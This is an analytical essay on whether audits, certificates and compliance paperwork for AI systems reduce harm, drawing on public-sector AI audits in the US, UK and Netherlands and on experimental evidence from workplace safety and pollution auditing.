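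In January, the VA Office of Inspector General sent VA an early warning, its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA then gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI subcommittee and made plans to add AI to the reporting form. The full report in June recommended that VA define which clinical uses it allows, consider using the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools, and include AI in its patient safety programmes. VA agreed to the last two recommendations and agreed "in principle" to the first. All three were still open in July, according to the inspector general. Once the form has a box for AI, the number of reported AI incidents should rise from zero, even if care is getting safer.

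### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

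The auditors also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. That department had not used its enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 problems are potential, and some may turn out to be harmless. Even if half were, the city would have missed most of the rest. Both tests took little effort, and an auditor who only read the enforcement workbook would have found neither failure. But the state auditors were checking the city, so we can't tell from their results whether any hiring tool discriminated.

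The city could review only what employers had published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. An outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer doesn't use such a tool, has interpreted the definition narrowly, or is ignoring the law. The EU's AI Act avoids some of this problem by requiring a provider that thinks its Annex III system isn't high-risk to write down why.

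The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and was paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. The audit may have contributed, but the city also had a new mayor, and the department had a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement.

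### Recruitment tools in the UK

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that make AI for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read their policies, interviewed staff and examined design documents, and checked them against data protection law.

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes a company whose privacy notice didn't match its practice. The notice stated that the company kept candidates' profiles for a year. But the year started again whenever the company added new information to a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. An auditor couldn't have found this by reading the notice without also checking how deletion worked.

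Other companies monitored their tools for bias by guessing candidates' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone, which the ICO considers too inaccurate for the purpose. These companies could follow their monitoring plans exactly and still miss discrimination. Another provider launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because, it said, the tool was "at least better than random", although it gave recruiters only indicative grades in a few areas. Some providers tried to leave all legal responsibility to the recruiters, usually through vague contracts.

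The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part, although according to the same document's summary, they accepted all of them. Where significant risks remained, the ICO followed up and confirmed that the companies had done work "towards implementing" its recommendations. That is better evidence than a promise, but it doesn't show that they finished. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than average, so these problems may be more common among those that didn't volunteer.

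### Good marks and a measured bias

South Wales Police and Gwent Police agreed to the ICO's first audit of police use of facial recognition, both live (comparing the faces of people walking past a camera with a police watchlist) and retrospective (searching for a face in stored images). ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) presents the audit as independent assurance. Nation.Cymru reported that both forces got the top rating, "high", but that South Wales Police had to correct how it documented retention periods. The forces had agreed the audit's scope with the ICO beforehand, according to Computer Weekly, and the published summary gave no details of the recommendations. ICO (2025) cautioned that the result did not amount to approval for other forces.

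The Essex Police audit shows how little the public can learn about the technology itself from such a rating. The ICO rated the force's data protection "reasonable" for live facial recognition and "high" for retrospective use, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex had stopped using the live system before the audit because of possible accuracy and bias problems. The last live deployment was on 26 August 2025. In March 2026 a University of Cambridge study found that the system correctly identified men more often than women, and black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups, Computer Weekly reported.

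A higher rate of correct matches for black people means that a black person on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than a white person on it. It doesn't mean that the system stops more innocent black people, which is measured separately.

The audit and the study don't contradict each other. The ICO examined how the force handled personal data, and found that staff had escalated the accuracy and bias risks to a working group and a strategic board. Its judgement of "reasonable" applies to that handling, not to the fairness of the cameras. Essex Police (2026) also lists an ISO 42001 accreditation among the evidence in its equality assessment, though that standard sets no limit on bias.

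Essex is also a point in favour of governance documents, because a concern about bias reached senior people and the force stopped using the system. By March 2026 it was preparing to start again after revising its policies and updating the software, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains that the force doesn't normally collect demographic data about its watchlists. An auditor would need those data to work out how many more black people the difference in match rates affects.

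The ICO later audited other police forces, and its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) lists visits to West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Its overall report in August 2026 found that compliance was mixed (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*), so South Wales and Gwent were evidently not typical.

### Recommendations that stay open

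The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, carried out an early audit of this kind. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) compared nine algorithms with the court's own framework, which covers governance, models and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. Some agencies had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.

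The Court chose the nine algorithms itself, so "six out of nine" isn't an estimate for the whole government. In its broader 2024 survey, 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public algorithm register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. The Court relied on what the bodies told it, so any systems they forgot or didn't recognise as AI are missing.

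New York is a rare case where audit recommendations can be tracked over several years. In 2023 the State Comptroller made three recommendations about the New York City government's use of AI. By August 2026 the city had only partly implemented each of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. It still had to write requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, rules on acceptable use, and arrangements for monitoring accuracy and bias. According to City & State (2026), the city pointed to a record number of tools in its latest yearly inventory, but that inventory relies on agencies to report their own tools. The Comptroller also audited four state agencies and found that safeguards had not kept pace with their use of AI, according to Government Technology.

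### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) seems to offer direct evidence that monitoring and good governance go together. The researchers used software to search reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for signs that organisations had followed the AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data protection law. For 77.1% of the incidents, they found no sign of the post-market monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act.

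An organisation's own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, and 87.5% of these counted as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders detected the other 456, of which only 5.3% counted as compliant or partly compliant.

Mumtaz and colleagues scored compliance with Article 72 using words about monitoring in the reports and the way the incident came to light. The score depends largely on the second. Suppose two supermarkets have the same monitoring plan and the same faulty hiring tool. At one, the weekly check catches the fault, and a newspaper mentions this. At the other, a journalist finds the fault first and doesn't ask about the plan. The first supermarket is likely to count as compliant and the second as non-compliant, despite their identical documents.

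Converted back to counts, the percentages mean that 21 of the 24 incidents detected internally were at least partly compliant, as were about 24 of the other 456. The total is about 45 of 480, or 9.4%, the same share in which the study found continuous monitoring under the NIST framework. The two scores therefore seem to rest on the same evidence. Because monitoring is also part of the NIST score, this weakens the argument that a similar pattern appears under two independent frameworks.

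The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). A significance test can rule out chance, but it can't correct a measurement that already includes the result it is meant to test. Even if the scoring were sound, the group is so small that the true rate behind 21 out of 24 could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%, at 95% confidence.

Another problem is that news stories about a biased algorithm seldom mention whether the company had an incident response plan, yet the study concludes that 92.7% of the incidents "lack" one. For data protection law, it classifies 92.2% of the relevant incidents as "insufficient evidence", which would also be a better label for the incidents said to lack a plan. Its abstract also reports that 99.6% of incidents lack evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but its coding table doesn't include the article that requires these assessments.

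"Non-compliance" doesn't accurately describe the incidents, because they happened between 2020 and 2026, before the AI Act's high-risk rules began to apply. Many of the organisations were also outside the EU or used systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

The study's labels for the NIST framework don't match NIST's text either:

| Part of the framework | Label in the study | What NIST's text covers |
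|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Prioritising risks and responding to them |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Strategies to maximise benefits and limit harm, including switching a system off |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks from third parties |
| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Response, recovery, communication, and monitoring after release |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability structures | A culture of considering and communicating risk |

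Monitoring after release belongs under MANAGE 4, and accountability structures belong under GOVERN 2. The study reports that organisations withdrew or suspended their system in 57.5% of incidents. That figure is plausible, but it does not measure how well organisations meet MANAGE 4.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and that well-run organisations may be better at monitoring as well as everything else. They also point out that the database probably misses incidents that companies found and fixed quietly. This omission probably explains much of the finding that outsiders detected 95% of the recorded incidents. In Yan and colleagues' study of cloud services, which used the companies' internal records, automatic monitors reported most incidents.

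A better version of the study would have experts read the incidents without knowing who discovered them, and would ask the organisations for their monitoring plans. Until someone does this, the 87.5% and 5.3% figures shouldn't be used as evidence that monitoring leads to compliance, let alone safety.

### Audits that repair the paperwork

Safety researchers worry that documents take the place of prevention. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", meaning things people do in the name of safety (such as writing plans and holding audits), from the "safety of work", meaning whether people get hurt. An organisation can do more safety work without making anyone safer.

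In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae sorted the corrective actions that followed safety audits by what each would change. Most repaired documents or other parts of the management system, and few dealt with a physical hazard. For the hiring tool, this would be like adding a field to the incident register instead of correcting how the software reads a career break.

Their count shows what audits lead organisations to do, but not how much each action achieves. Naming the person authorised to switch off a tool changes only the paperwork, yet it could prevent more harm than ten small changes to the software. Still, an auditor should worry if a company has closed twenty findings without changing the tool.

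Some deadly accidents have happened soon after a favorable audit. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. About six months earlier, a team from Esso's parent company had assessed the plant's safety management system and was satisfied with it. The inquiry found that Esso had never carried out a hazard study it had planned for the part of the plant that exploded. In September 2012 more than 250 people died in a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, many of them behind locked exits and barred windows. A few weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A court later found that the fire was arson, but the locked exits were still a safety failure.

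The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. The EU introduced unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers largely in response to this case. The AI Act doesn't expressly require notified bodies to make such visits.

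These cases show that an organisation can pass an audit while a deadly hazard is present. They can't show how often this happens, because there are no inquiries into the accidents that audits prevented. To learn whether audits reduce harm, researchers have to compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones.

### What inspections and certificates change

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces for inspection, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26% more. The inspectors visited the sites and could impose fines, so these results reflect more than document review.

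Certificates have a weaker record. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for safety management systems that works much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but after allowing for this, the researchers still estimated that it reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Because certification was not randomly assigned, some of the difference may come from managers who decided to take safety seriously and got certified as part of that effort.

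ISO 9001, the general quality standard, seems to do less for safety. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not. The adopters grew faster and were more likely to survive. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. A management system appears to help most with what it is designed to manage, so an information security certificate probably won't make a supermarket's hiring tool fairer.

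Research on surgical checklists offers a warning about relying on written procedures. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that after surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Ontario required its hospitals to use such checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance, even though the hospitals reported completing the checklist nearly every time. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, and the first study had no control group, so the two results differ less than they appear to. But completing a checklist is clearly not enough to get the results that a committed team can achieve with it.

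The best evidence about auditors themselves comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Each factory hired and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit regardless of the actual level. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone repeat a sample of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors became 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

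More visits alone did not have this effect. In another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same researchers and the regulator more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories. Average pollution hardly changed. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding, so the extra visits rarely led to a penalty.

### Distraction or exposure

Critics of paper compliance have a strong case where documents are easy to produce and nobody compares them with practice. Staff who maintain a register have less time for the tool itself, and managers who see complete paperwork may stop asking questions. Neither the VA's error reporting system nor New York's enforcement workbook helped to find the problems it was meant to detect.

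Auditors could show those failures only because they had something written to test, though the documents did not make anybody safer by themselves. The state auditors in New York had a legal requirement to check against and 32 published bias audits to reread. The ICO could show that a company kept profiles for too long because the company had promised to delete them after a year. Without a written duty, a regulator would also find it hard to impose a fine.

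The evidence fits both arguments if the effect of documents is separated from the effect of checks. Inspections reduced injuries when an outsider with legal powers visited the workplace. Audits reduced pollution when the auditor no longer depended on the factory and someone repeated the measurements. There is little evidence that writing a better plan alone reduces harm, and some evidence that certification helps. All of this evidence concerns injuries and pollution, which are easier to count than unfair rankings.

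For AI, this favours some audit practices over others:

- Repeating the check, as New York's state auditors did, over asking whether someone performed it.
- Test complaints and unannounced visits over appointments that leave time to tidy up.
- Auditors whom a regulator or a common fund assigns and pays, with a second auditor repeating some of the work. This has the best experimental support.
- Corrective actions that change the tool or the way people use it. An auditor can count how many of last year's did, and ask about the rest if almost all changed only documents.
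- Penalties that follow from what the audit finds, since extra visits without them achieved little in Gujarat.

Regulators could test these practices on AI directly. Suppose a regulator inspects a random half of the employers that use hiring tools and compares the two halves a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 9.4%, the size of the effect in California, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

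N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.906) / 0.094² ≈ 1,700

incidents in the group without inspections. At 40 incidents per employer each year, that is 43 employers in each half. The formula assumes that incidents occur independently. One faulty version can affect many employers at once, so the real number would be higher, perhaps several times higher.

For its count, the regulator should send every employer's tool the same pairs of CVs, identical except for a career break, and record how often the tool ranks the two CVs differently. It should not use the incident registers, because inspected employers would probably start recording incidents they used to miss and would look more dangerous as a result.
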